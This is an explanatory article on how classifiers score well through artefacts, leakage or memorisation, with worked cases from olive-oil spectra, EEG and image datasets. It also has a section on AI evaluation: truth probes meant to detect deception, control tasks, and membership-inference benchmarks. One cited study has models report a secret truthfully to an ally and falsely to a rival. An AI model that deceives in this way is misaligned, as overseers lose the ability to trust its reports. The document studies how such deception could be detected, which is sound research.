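With this kind of shared noise, accuracy levels off as pixels are added, as described in the section on separability. Suppose the grades differ by one standard deviation in every pixel, and the noise in any two pixels has a correlation of 0.2. The best possible accuracy is then 74% with two pixels, 85% with 20 and 86% with 35, and it never exceeds 87%. A single difference in brightness, measured in many pixels, can therefore produce a steep rise like the one in the paper.

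The error bars in this experiment show the standard deviation over the 20 selections of pixels. They don't include the uncertainty from testing the same 19 or 20 oils every time. If the selections give similar results, that uncertainty is much larger than the error bars suggest.

### Is the "empty" region really empty?

The first 50 pixels cover wavelengths from 338 to 360 nm, according to the calibration formula in Venturini, Sperti and colleagues (2023), *Dataset of Fluorescence Spectra and Chemical Parameters of Olive Oils*. Fluorescence normally has a longer wavelength than the light that causes it, so an oil lit at 395 nm shouldn't fluoresce at these wavelengths. Michelucci and Venturini are right that the region contains no direct chemical signal, but light of other wavelengths can scatter inside a spectrometer and reach these pixels.

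Spectrecology's *STS Product Sheet* (2020) lists stray light of less than 0.25% at 450 nm for this type of spectrometer, and a dynamic range (the ratio of the largest signal to the noise floor) of 4,600 to 1. If a strong signal fills the detector's range, stray light of 0.25% would be about 11 times the noise floor. The sheet also gives a measuring range of 350–800 nm for the visible-light model, so about half of the first 50 pixels lie outside it.

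The amount of stray light depends on how strongly an oil absorbs and emits light, so it could reveal the oil's grade. The paper reports that lampante oils absorb most of the LED light that other oils scatter, and it attributes part of the covariance pattern to stray LED light. Cutting out 380–420 nm removes the LED peak but leaves the LED light that landed on other pixels. The classifier may therefore have used the oil's absorbance, a chemical property, recorded in pixels that were supposed to be empty.

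Another possible cause is drift in the detector. Even in darkness, a detector records a small signal, and Michelucci and Venturini warn that this signal can differ with the order of measurement. The group measured all the oils in one day, but its 2021 and 2023 papers don't give the order. In the public data, six of the eight virgin oils are listed consecutively, as are seven of the ten extra virgin oils. If the group measured the oils in this order, a slow drift would have given each of these blocks its own baseline. Leaving a whole oil out of training wouldn't remove this problem, because its neighbours in the block would still be in the training data.

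Stray light would reflect a real difference between the oils, while drift would be an artefact. Either could change the level of many neighbouring pixels at once, and a classifier could use that change even without high-dimensional data. The public data contain raw spectra, so researchers could check whether the level in the first 50 pixels rises with the height of the LED peak.

The next experiments, Ra4 and Rb4, divided the spectrum into windows of 20, 50, 200 or 400 pixels and trained a separate forest on each. In pixels 0–400, which the paper also calls chemically empty, small windows reached about 70–80% accuracy. With 400-pixel windows, accuracy was about 80% across the detector. The paper interprets this plateau as an effect of dimensionality that doesn't depend on the chemical signal.

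However, the calibration formula shows that pixels 0–400 extend to 522 nm, or further if the paper renumbered the pixels after the cut. The paper's description of the spectrum limits the noise-only region to wavelengths below 380 nm, about the first 94 pixels. It reports weak fluorescence from 420 to 630 nm, mainly from oxidation products. More than half of the supposedly empty pixels therefore lie in a region with some chemical information.

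The plateau is also based on very few measurements. A 1,024-pixel detector fits only two 400-pixel windows that don't overlap. One contains the weak fluorescence and the other most of the chlorophyll signal, so similar accuracies in both are unsurprising.

### What did the importance maps measure?

Experiments Ra5 and Rb5 used SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) to examine which pixels the classifiers relied on. SHAP takes the difference between a model's output for one sample and its average output, and divides it among the features. A feature's share is its average effect on the output over all the orders in which the features could be added.

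Michelucci and Venturini averaged the absolute SHAP values in each window. With windows of 400 pixels, the region they called noise was about as important as the main fluorescence peaks, or more important. They concluded that the model used the high-dimensional background instead of specific chemical markers.

But each window had its own separately trained forest. The forest for pixels 0–400 never received the main peaks, so SHAP had to assign its entire output to pixels in that window. The maps can show that each window contains something a forest can use, but not that a forest trained on the whole spectrum would rely more on the background than on the peaks.

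The maps may not show how useful each window is for classifying new oils. A random forest fits its training data almost perfectly, whatever the labels. Suppose a forest predicts the probability that an oil is extra virgin, with an average output of 0.63. If it fits every spectrum perfectly, the SHAP values add up to +0.37 for each extra virgin oil and −0.63 for each lampante oil, in every window. If the paper calculated SHAP values on training spectra, which it doesn't specify, windows of the same width could look similarly important even if some were useless for prediction.

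Correlation between pixels makes such maps harder to interpret. *Spectral Model eXplainer* (Ribeiro, Melquiades and colleagues, 2026) points out that SHAP was not designed for spectra, where neighbouring variables are strongly correlated. Scores for single variables can therefore give fragmented and chemically inconsistent explanations. The paper's method instead scores whole spectral zones chosen by experts. For the olive oils, training one forest on the full spectrum and adding up importance by zone would compare background and peaks more fairly.

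### What do the experiments support?

A classifier can predict an oil's grade from wavelengths where the oil emits no light. An importance map will highlight those wavelengths because it shows whatever helps the prediction. A chemist who saw high importance at 350 nm might report a new marker of quality when the signal was stray light or detector drift. The unstable intensities in the ovarian-cancer data could mislead researchers in the same way.

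The olive-oil results do not support the stronger claim that classifiers reach near-perfect accuracy when chemical distinctions are absent. Most of the accuracies are between 80% and 90%, and the grades differ chemically. In the public data, acidity ranges from 0.16% to 0.26% in extra virgin oils and from 0.7% to 2.16% in the lampante oils with a recorded value. None of the experiments on real data had a control like S1, in which the classes were identical. Such a control could split the 12 extra virgin oils at random into two groups and test whether a classifier can tell them apart.

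Nobody appears to have published a replication of these experiments or a comment on them. An exact replication would need the original selection of oils, because the public data set described by Venturini and colleagues in 2023 has only 10 extra virgin, 8 virgin and 6 lampante oils. Always answering "extra virgin" is right for 56% of the extra virgin and virgin oils in that set, compared with 60% in the paper.

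## Where does this mislead the evaluation of AI models?

Researchers who study AI models often train a classifier and treat its accuracy as a measure of whether a model's internal activity reflects the truth of a statement, whether a text was in a model's training data, or whether two models write differently. The inputs usually have hundreds or thousands of features, so a high score can come from memorisation, a flawed test, or many tiny differences that have little to do with the question.

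### Can a probe score well without finding anything in the model?

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes while it processes an input. If a linear probe can separate true from false statements on held-out data, researchers may conclude that the model represents truth in a simple form. Some hope to use such probes to detect deception.

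A language model can have thousands of activations at each layer, while probing data sets often contain only hundreds or thousands of examples. A linear probe can then fit any labels on its training data, and even held-out accuracy can be misleading if the test examples are closely related to training examples.

This happened in experiments on whether Llama-2-13B, a language model with 5,120 activations per layer for each position in a text, represents the XOR of two features. The XOR of two yes-or-no features is "yes" when exactly one of them is "yes". The data included about 1,500 true and false statements that a city is in a certain country, and about 1,500 negated ones. The researchers trained linear probes on 80% of each set and tested them on the rest. Some probes scored well below 50%, which shouldn't happen with a large test set that is independent of the training data.

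Including both statements and their negations can raise or lower a probe's accuracy. Suppose every statement in the data is paired with its negation, and a probe detects the city and country but ignores the word "not". For 80% of the test statements, the other statement in the pair is in the training data, and the probe predicts that statement's label. If the label is truth, the two statements always have opposite labels, so all these predictions are wrong. The probe is right half the time on the remaining 20%, which gives an overall accuracy of 10%.

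If the label is the XOR of "true" and "negated", a statement and its negation always have the same label. "Paris is in France" is true but not negated, and "Paris is not in France" is negated but not true, so both are labelled 1. The same probe now scores 90%, although it has only memorised cities.

A probe that recognises only the country can still score below 50%, because of the same bias as in leave-one-out tests. Suppose ten statements mention India, five of them true and five false. A probe that picks the more common training label for each country, and breaks ties at random, would be right only about 26% of the time. One of the researchers later repeated the experiment with 10,000 generated texts, to check that such low scores don't occur in larger data sets.

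### How much can a probe memorise?

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels. The paper studies probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Its control task randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its part-of-speech accuracy minus its accuracy on the control task.

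| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes reach up to 92.8% accuracy on random tags even in held-out sentences, because most words in those sentences also occur in the training sentences. A probe that identifies a word can therefore reproduce the tag that word had in training. A probe with low selectivity may still have found real grammatical information, but we can't tell this from its accuracy, because memorising words could have produced a similar score.

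Judging a model's layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify the word.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy is therefore to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for unknown words. A difference in accuracy between the real task and the control may then partly reflect a difference in difficulty.

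Newer controls target the specific shortcut available in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on language models' internal states at different points in their written reasoning, to predict whether inserting a state into another run of the model would recover the answer. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position in the reasoning.

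One control gave all states at the same position the same random label, which a probe could predict only from the position. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, so they had learned more than position. The average gain in auROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

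### Why do probes work on networks with random weights?

A network passes on information about its input even if it has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tested how much this contributes to the performance of a probe that reads spatial information from a language model. The experiment kept the model's embeddings (the numbers that represent each word at the input) and randomised the weights of the later layers 100 times. A linear probe on the last randomised layer still explained about 38% of the variance.

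The trained model did better by about 25 standard deviations of the random results, so training had added spatial structure. But a comparison with random guessing would have made information already in the embeddings appear to come from the later layers.

Random layers can even make new combinations of features available to a linear probe. Suppose two features, a and b, each have the value +1 or −1. Their XOR depends on the product ab, which no weighted sum of a and b can reproduce. A common type of artificial neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. For equal weights, its output is

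max(0, a + b) = ½(1 + a + b + ab)

in all four cases. A linear probe can subtract the terms for a and b, which leaves the product. Other non-zero weights also produce a product term, so a layer of random neurons usually contains enough information for a linear probe to find the XOR. High accuracy on an XOR is therefore not enough to show that a model learned to compute it.

### Does a truth probe detect truth?

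A probe can detect a real property of a model, but not the one the researchers wanted to measure. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), language models had access to a secret bit, and the task required them to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true answer and the required answer are always the same. If the training data contain only such cases, a probe for truth and a probe for the required answer have the same labels, so they are the same classifier.

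With a rival, the prescribed answer and the true answer are opposites, so a probe that tracks the prescribed answer ranks the cases in the wrong order for truth. At the final layer, probes trained only on truthful cases had an auROC near zero with rivals. Probes trained on both kinds of cases, with the code for the model's answers randomised, reached 1.000. The activations still contained the truth, but training on the original labels had not produced a probe that detected it.

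A similar ambiguity arises whenever two properties always occur together in the training data. If all the code is in Spanish and all the prose is in English, a classifier meant to tell code from prose may learn to recognise the language instead. More test examples of the same kind can't reveal this, because both rules give the right answer on all of them.

High accuracy on test examples that are independent of the training data shows that activations differ with the label in the tested situations, but it isn't enough to show what the model believes or whether it uses the information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* makes the same distinction, treating its perfect score as a result about what can be decoded.

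### Can a test for training data succeed without the model?

Membership inference is the task of determining whether a text was in a model's training data. Researchers use it to study privacy, detect copyrighted material and check whether a model has already seen benchmark questions. They call the methods attacks and evaluate them on texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). Many attacks rely on how well the model predicts the text.

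This evaluation works only if members and non-members come from the same distribution. Any classifier that never queries the model then has a true accuracy of 50%, so a higher true accuracy must come from information in the model. If the distributions differ, a classifier can be right every time without any information from the model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding the same opening phrase to every member. An attack could then identify members by that phrase without using the model.

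Developers of large models often don't provide a random sample of texts held out of training, so researchers have collected non-members afterwards, often from more recent texts. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested eight of these data sets with "blind" attacks, which never query a model. On every data set, a blind attack did better than the best published attack. The table gives the share of members each attack found on four of the data sets, at a fixed false-alarm rate.

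| Data set | How members and non-members differ | False alarms | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia pages from before 2017 or from 2023 onwards | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg | Books added to the site before or after February 2019 | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI | Image captions in the original English or translated by machine | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
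| Research papers | Posted in February or March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

One simple blind attack on WikiMIA checked whether the latest date in a text was before 2023, and it found 52.3% of members. The 94.7% came from a classifier that used only which words appear in each text. Das and colleagues trained it on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest, so the result isn't explained by the classifier memorising its training texts.

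Attempts to match the two groups often left differences between them. Both groups in the Gutenberg set contained only books originally published between 1850 and 1910, but the site had changed the format of the information it places before each book, for example by replacing ".htm" with ".html" in links. Even with this information removed, a blind attack on the text itself found 16.6% of members. For the research papers, a gap of one month was enough to change the vocabulary. Papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a term from a conference template.

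These results show that the two groups differ in each data set. The published attacks may still have learned something from the models, but the evaluations can't show that they did. For the research papers, the blind attack was only slightly better than the published one, so the problem there is small in absolute terms.

### What happened when researchers removed the differences?

Wang and colleagues used the order in which a model sees its training data. Developers shuffle the texts before training, so the texts seen before and after any point in training have the same distribution. If the developers saved a copy of the model at that point, that copy was trained on the earlier texts (members) but not the later ones (non-members).

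When this method was applied to Pythia, a family of open language models, blind classifiers had an auROC between 0.490 and 0.505. Six published attacks did hardly better, at 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly above 0.5. The standard error was about 0.013, so a very weak attack with a true auROC of 0.51 could have gone unnoticed.

Attacks that use more compute do find a signal. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) trained additional reference models for comparison and studied GPT-2-style models with up to a billion parameters. Their attack succeeded, but its auROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The failures on Pythia are therefore not evidence that language models keep no trace of individual training texts.

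*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for OLMo 2, a language model whose developers published all its training data. The researchers selected members (texts in the training data) and non-members with similar word frequencies and, where possible, similar dates and text quality. A blind classifier based on word counts had an average auROC of 0.50, which is chance level, while the best attacks reached 0.68. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, the auROC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42, so a mismatch can affect the results more than membership does.

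Some of the 0.68 may come from how they chose the non-members. They discarded a candidate if at least 20% of its 13-token sequences also occurred in the training data. This removes texts with many common phrases from the non-members only, and language models predict common phrases easily. Wang and colleagues warn that such one-sided filtering changes the distribution, and cite an earlier benchmark in which a word-count classifier reached an auROC of 0.86 on some splits. An auROC of 0.50 from such a classifier rules out differences in word frequency that it can detect, but the two groups can still differ in how predictable their phrases are.

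*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) requires a comparison to pass a blind test before its results are interpreted: a classifier that sees only the text should not be able to separate members from non-members. In six comparisons, members and non-members came from different collections, and the classifier had an auROC of about 0.95. In comparisons within one collection, its auROC was between 0.48 and 0.54, which is near chance. The paper bases its conclusions on the within-collection comparisons and reports the six failures to demonstrate the check.

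### What does it mean if a classifier can tell data sets apart?

In some studies, a classifier has to identify the source of an image or text. High accuracy on held-out data then shows that the sources differ, as in the two-sample tests described at the start, but not whether they differ in content, style or file processing.

In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained neural networks to recognise which of three large image collections a picture came from. The collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp, all contain varied images from the internet. A network trained on a million images from each correctly identified the source of 84.7% of held-out images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty researchers who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked averaged 45.4%.

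To test whether the network was memorising images, Liu and He drew three random subsets from YFCC and labelled them as different data sets. With up to 10,000 images per subset, a network reached 100% training accuracy, but its held-out accuracy was about 33%. With 100,000 images, training failed because there were too many arbitrary labels to memorise. But for the real collections, held-out accuracy rose from 72.4% with 10,000 images per collection to 84.7% with a million.

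This control makes memorisation and leakage unlikely explanations for the 84.7%. It can't rule out an artefact, because all three subsets came from the same collection and would share any artefacts it had. Liu and He therefore blurred the images, added noise, changed the colours or lowered the resolution. Accuracy was still between 68% and 81%, and they concluded that the networks relied on more than low-level traces.

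Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute this. The original images differ in size between collections, and resizing them all to 224 by 224 pixels leaves traces that depend on the original size. To test this, they gave three trained networks artificial textures with no recognisable content. The networks assigned 75–83% of the textures originally 100 by 100 pixels to DataComp, where this size is common, and 49–57% of those originally 640 by 640 pixels to CC, where that size is common.

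When Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank all images to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged them, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. They also trained networks only on the detail lost when an image is shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels and enlarged again. These networks classified 88–89% of images correctly, more than the networks trained on the images themselves. The lost detail can include edges and textures from the scene, so this result doesn't completely isolate the effect of resizing. But together with the artificial textures, it is good evidence that image size contributes to the accuracy.

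They also argue that the collections differ little in content. They used features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, to sort the images into three clusters, which matched the collections for only 47% of images. But clustering groups images by their main differences and, like other methods based on distances, can miss a small difference that a trained classifier would use. A linear classifier trained on DINOv2 features was right for 67% of images, although it may have used remaining traces of image size. The clustering result shows only that the source isn't the main way these images differ.

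### How do small differences identify a text's source?

Text collections can be just as easy to tell apart. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, studied C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, which developers use to train language models. All three come from the same public archive of web pages and went through similar filtering, yet a classifier identified the correct collection for 74.8% of held-out texts. With only C4 and FineWeb to choose between, a classifier was right about 87% of the time, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%.

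No single property explained the result. Removing line breaks, lists and other formatting lowered the classifier's accuracy to 72%. A simpler classifier that used only word counts reached 63%. These results are consistent with many weak differences in format, vocabulary and content adding up.

The effect is stronger for text written by different language models. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected answers to the same prompts from five chat models released in 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A classifier identified the correct model for 97.1% of held-out answers, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was about 50% when the classifier saw only the first token (a word or part of a word) and levelled off after about 256 tokens.

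Word choice alone contains much of this information. When Sun and colleagues removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words, accuracy was still 88.9%. Shuffling the letters reduced it to 39.1%. Even common words such as "the" and "and" differed in frequency.

Small differences in word frequency add up according to the law for mean shifts. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of one model's words and 4% of another's. In a 250-word answer, it then appears 12.5 times on average for the first model and 10 times for the second, with a standard deviation of about 3.3. A classifier that uses only this word can reach at most about 65% accuracy. With twenty independent words that each provide as much evidence, the limit rises to about 96%, although a reader would probably notice none of these differences.

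As a control, Sun and colleagues compared answers from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, that differed only in the method for choosing each next word. Accuracy in telling two methods apart was between 50.0% and 59.6%. The much higher scores for different models therefore reflect differences between the models' outputs. They don't show that one model knows more or reasons differently, since a preference for certain words or for bullet points could produce the same scores. The answers do seem to differ somewhat in content, because accuracy was still 58.1% after another model had summarised them.

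A low score also depends on the classifier. In Mansour and Heckel's experiments, a classifier with 160 million parameters could barely tell GPT-4o's answers from DeepSeek-V3's, with 51% accuracy. One based on a model with 8 billion parameters reached 70%. For most other pairs of models, even the small classifier did well.

Mansour and Heckel suggest that DeepSeek-V3's training data may have included GPT-4o's answers to the same collection of prompts. This fits their finding that the two models were easier to distinguish on two other collections. When they trained a third model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on GPT-4o's answers, the accuracy of telling it apart from GPT-4o fell from 97.4% to 79.8%. Such training can therefore make two models' answers more alike, but similar answers don't prove that one model was trained on the other's.

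## Which checks reveal where a high accuracy came from?

The blind attacks and probe control tasks in the last section are special cases of checks that work for any classifier. Each check changes one part of the data or the analysis. If accuracy then falls, or stays high when it should fall, that rules out some explanations, but no single check rules out all of them.

### What does a fresh test set settle?

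The simplest check is to stop changing the classifier, collect new samples and test it on them once. Memorising the training samples doesn't help it classify new ones, and the new labels can't have leaked, because nobody had them when the analyst built the classifier. A lucky result is also unlikely to repeat on a reasonably large set of new samples.

The analyst has to fix the coefficients as well as the features before testing a classifier. In the ovarian-cancer dispute, one research group took 18 mass-to-charge values that had separated cancers from controls in one data set and applied them to a later one, which it treated as a blinded test set. The values separated cancers from controls perfectly, even though Baggerly and colleagues found that most of the differences had changed direction. A classifier with fixed coefficients would probably have failed, but one refitted to the later data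 using the same values could succeed.

A fresh test set also misses any artefact that the new data share with the old. PlantVillage is a collection of 54,305 photographs of single leaves, in 38 classes of species and disease. *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* (Noyan, 2022) reports that one network was 99% accurate on held-out PlantVillage images but 31% accurate on images from other online collections. The other images may have been harder, but testing on more photographs taken in the same way could not have revealed a shared artefact.

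### How does a permutation test work?

A permutation test measures how well the same analysis scores when the labels are meaningless:

1. Run the whole analysis with the real labels and record the accuracy.
2. Shuffle the labels among the samples, leave the features unchanged, and run the whole analysis again from the beginning.
3. Repeat the second step B times, for example 999.
4. Count the shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one.

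The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of such runs) / (B + 1)

Under the null hypothesis in *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017), the features and labels are independent. The real labelling is then just one more random labelling, and its score is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 runs. A p-value of 0.05 or less therefore occurs at most 5% of the time. The formula also counts the real run, so 99 shuffles can't give a p-value below 0.01.

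This argument holds for any analysis if the analyst repeats every step that uses the labels after each shuffle. In the textbook example of leaked feature selection, accuracy on noise is about 97% with either the real or the shuffled labels, so the p-value is not small. If the analyst instead picks the features once and shuffles the labels afterwards, the shuffled runs average about 50%. The p-value then takes its lowest possible value, and the test appears to confirm an accuracy that comes entirely from leakage.

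Choosing among classifiers has a similar effect. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, simulated 40 people with no difference between the classes and chose the best of eight classifiers. Shuffling the labels only after this choice gave a significant result in 24% of simulations, while repeating the choice for every shuffle gave one in 4%. These rates are rough because each setting had only 25 to 30 simulations, but theory predicts a difference in this direction.

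The division into folds can also bias a test that shuffles the labels. In a real data set, Alve first kept the folds that balanced the classes under the original labels. The shuffled runs then had an average auROC of 0.471 instead of about 0.5, which made the real result look slightly better by comparison. The old folds no longer balanced the shuffled classes, which probably caused the same bias that affects leave-one-out tests. Drawing new folds for every shuffle removed the bias.

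If each person contributes several recordings, the analyst has to shuffle the labels between people and keep each person's recordings together. Alve simulated 20 to 80 people with 8 to 30 recordings each, again with no real difference. A test that treated the recordings as independent was significant in 70–80% of simulations, compared with 2.5–10% for a permutation test that shuffled labels by person. When the data come from several sites or from matched pairs, the analyst should shuffle labels only within each site or pair.

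A permutation test can't correct for choices the analyst made before fixing the procedure. It also can't distinguish an artefact from a real effect, because shuffling the labels breaks their link with both.

### What does a significant accuracy prove?

Checking whether a classifier beats chance amounts to the two-sample test described at the start. Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021) studied how good this test is in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing*. They split the samples into training and test halves and considered two kinds of permutation. One shuffles all the labels and retrains the classifier each time. The other keeps the trained classifier and shuffles only the test labels, which is much faster. Both keep the rate of false alarms at or below the chosen level if the split is clean. The faster version won't detect test labels that have leaked into training.

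They also proved that both versions are consistent. If the classifier's true accuracy stays at least a fixed amount above 50%, the probability of detecting the difference approaches 100% as the sample grows, whatever the classifier and the number of features. At the 5% level, 20 permutations are enough for this, and fewer than 19 can't produce a p-value of 0.05. More permutations make the p-value more precise.

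Accuracy is not the most sensitive measure, however. For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, the standard alternative is Hotelling's test, which compares the class means directly. Kim and colleagues analysed small differences in the means when p grows in proportion to N. With equal classes, a known covariance and half the data used for training, the probability of detecting a difference at the 5% level is about

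Φ(N D² / √(32p) − 1.645) for Hotelling's test

Φ(N D² / √(32πp) − 1.645) for the accuracy of LDA

where D² is again the sum of squared mean shifts. The efficiency of the accuracy test is therefore 1/√π, or about 0.564, and it needs about 1.77 times as many samples for the same result. This factor is the product of two losses. Splitting the data costs a factor of √(1/2), and recording only whether each answer is right, instead of how far the sample lies from the boundary, costs √(2/π).

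With 1,000 samples, 1,000 features and a best possible accuracy of 62%, these formulas give a detection rate of about 70% for Hotelling's test and 35% for a test based on accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same ratio when the covariance is unknown and both methods ignore the correlations between features.

They recommend a purpose-built test when data are scarce and the researcher can specify the expected difference, and a flexible classifier when data are plentiful or highly structured and the difference is hard to describe. Hotelling's test compares only means, so it cannot detect a difference that is only in variance.

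A significant result in any test shows that the two distributions differ somehow, but not that they differ in the property of interest. Alve analysed wrist-activity recordings from 23 people with depression and 32 controls, and obtained an auROC of 0.928 with a p-value of 0.005. But five of the patients were in hospital, where ward routine could affect activity, and patients had fewer days of recordings than controls on average (17.1 against 22.7). Leaving out the hospital patients hardly changed the result. Matching the groups on recording length gave an auROC of 0.890, but Alve did not complete a permutation test for that comparison. Depression remains a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it comes from these comparisons, not the p-value.

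### Can holding out whole groups expose an artefact?

In group hold-out, the analyst trains the classifier on data from some instruments, sessions or sources and tests it on data from others. This prevents the classifier from matching test samples to near-copies in the training data, and it lowers accuracy if the classifier relies on something specific to one group.

A dispute about identifying objects from brain activity shows the strength and limits of this check. Spampinato and colleagues recorded electrical brain activity (EEG) from six people looking at photographs of 40 kinds of object, and reported 83% accuracy, where chance level is 2.5%. Each person saw all 50 photographs of a kind in one block. EEG signals drift slowly, so recordings from the same block resemble each other whatever is on the screen. Every block supplied both training and test samples.

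*Training on the test set?* (Li, Johansen and colleagues, 2018) reports about 93% accuracy from running the original code on the published data. Accuracy fell to chance when whole blocks were held out. Each person had seen each class in only one block, so holding out blocks meant the classifier had to learn every class from other people's recordings. Chance accuracy could therefore also mean that brain responses differ too much between people for the classifier to generalize.

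Li and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in a further experiment. They showed the photographs to one person in random order, and accuracy was again at chance. When they labeled each photograph by its block number instead of its object, accuracy rose far above chance, even though each block now contained many kinds of object.

The original group replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020). They accepted that slow drift had inflated their result, but reported about 50% accuracy after filtering it out. They argued that Li and colleagues' sessions, which lasted over 23 minutes without reported breaks, had tired the viewer and increased the drift. But their own shorter experiment with random order also gave chance accuracy for the object classes. They attributed this to weaker brain responses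 under that design.

Holding out a whole session is not enough if every session has the same artefact. In *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2020), testing on a separate session lowered accuracy, but accuracy fell to chance only when the two sessions presented the objects in different orders. The held-out group has to differ from the training groups in whatever the analyst suspects is inflating the accuracy. Each group also needs samples of both classes. If one instrument measured all the patients and another measured all the controls, no way of splitting the data can separate the effect of the disease from that of the instrument.

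### When does standardising each sample help?

Standardising a sample means subtracting the mean of its features from each feature, then dividing by their standard deviation. Michelucci and Venturini recommend checking whether accuracy collapses after this step, and treating a signal as chemically meaningful only if it passes this and similar checks.

Standardising each sample completely removes the simplest differences in noise. If every feature is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in one class and 1.1 in the other, dividing each sample by its own standard deviation cancels the factor of 1.1. The standardised classes have identical distributions, so accuracy falls to chance. Subtracting each sample's mean likewise removes a constant offset, such as the one in experiment S3.

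But many artefacts remain after standardising. Suppose one class has 21% higher variance than the other in half of 1,000 features and 21% lower variance in the other half. The average variance is the same in both classes, so standardising changes almost nothing, and the ideal rule is still about 99% accurate.

Standardising can also remove a real effect or create a false one. If one grade of oil fluoresces more brightly at every wavelength, standardising removes that difference. If a real peak doubles the overall standard deviation of the spectra in one class, dividing by it halves the noise in all the empty channels of that class. A classifier could then separate the classes using channels that did not differ between them before.

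### What can features that carry no information reveal?

A negative control is a set of features that should be useless for the task. The analyst runs the same procedure on these features alone. If accuracy is above chance, something other than the intended signal separates the classes.

Noyan reduced each PlantVillage photograph to eight background pixels, four from the corners and four from the middles of the sides. A random forest trained on these pixels identified the correct class for 49.0% of held-out images, compared with 2.6% for random guessing among 38 equally sized classes. Pixels from the same positions in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on uniform backgrounds, gave 11.7%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Differences in lighting or background between the plant classes are therefore a likely cause of the high PlantVillage accuracy. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification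 using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) describes similar tests in which small, seemingly blank patches gave above-chance accuracy in every image collection examined.

Removing the background wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because lighting and focus also affect the leaf. As evidence, Noyan trained classifiers on a single measure of blur. They reached 11.7% accuracy for whole images and 10.0% for leaves alone. This evidence is weak, because always naming the largest class would do about as well if that class contains a tenth of the images.

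Baggerly and colleagues used the unstable low-mass region of the ovarian spectra as a "negative test", to see how much better predictions were where they expected real structure. This comparison is more informative than only checking whether predictions from the control region beat chance. It should use equal numbers of features. Small differences between classes add up across features, so a control region with few features can seem almost free of such differences.

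Recordings made without a stimulus can also serve as a negative control. Palazzo and colleagues tested recordings from the ten seconds of blank screen between blocks, which a classifier relying on drift should assign to a neighbouring class. Accuracy was only slightly above chance. This counts against drift as the explanation for their remaining 50% accuracy, although the chance accuracy with stimuli in random order supports it.

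The check misses artefacts that affect only the informative features, such as proteins that decay during storage. It gives a false alarm if the control features carry information, which stray light may have caused in the olive-oil spectra.

### Why collect both classes in random order?

Measuring samples in random order prevents some artefacts instead of detecting them. The researcher uses random numbers to set the order of all the samples before measuring any. Drift, wear and breakdowns then affect both classes alike, apart from chance differences.

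If a laboratory measures 30 controls and then 30 patients, the two groups' average positions in the measurement order are 30 places apart. If the order is random, the gap is typically about 4.5 places. This smaller imbalance can still help a classifier a little, but a permutation test accounts for it because every shuffled labelling is an order that could have occurred. Mixing the classes evenly within each batch reduces the imbalance further.

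Randomising the measurements can't remove differences that arose earlier. If patients' blood came from one hospital and controls' blood from another, the samples already differ when they reach the laboratory.

### Do accuracy curves separate overfitting from real differences?

Michelucci and Venturini also propose checking how accuracy changes with the number of samples and the number of features. They write that with overfitting, accuracy usually improves as the number of samples falls, because memorising becomes easier, while with true high-dimensional separability, it rises with the number of features.

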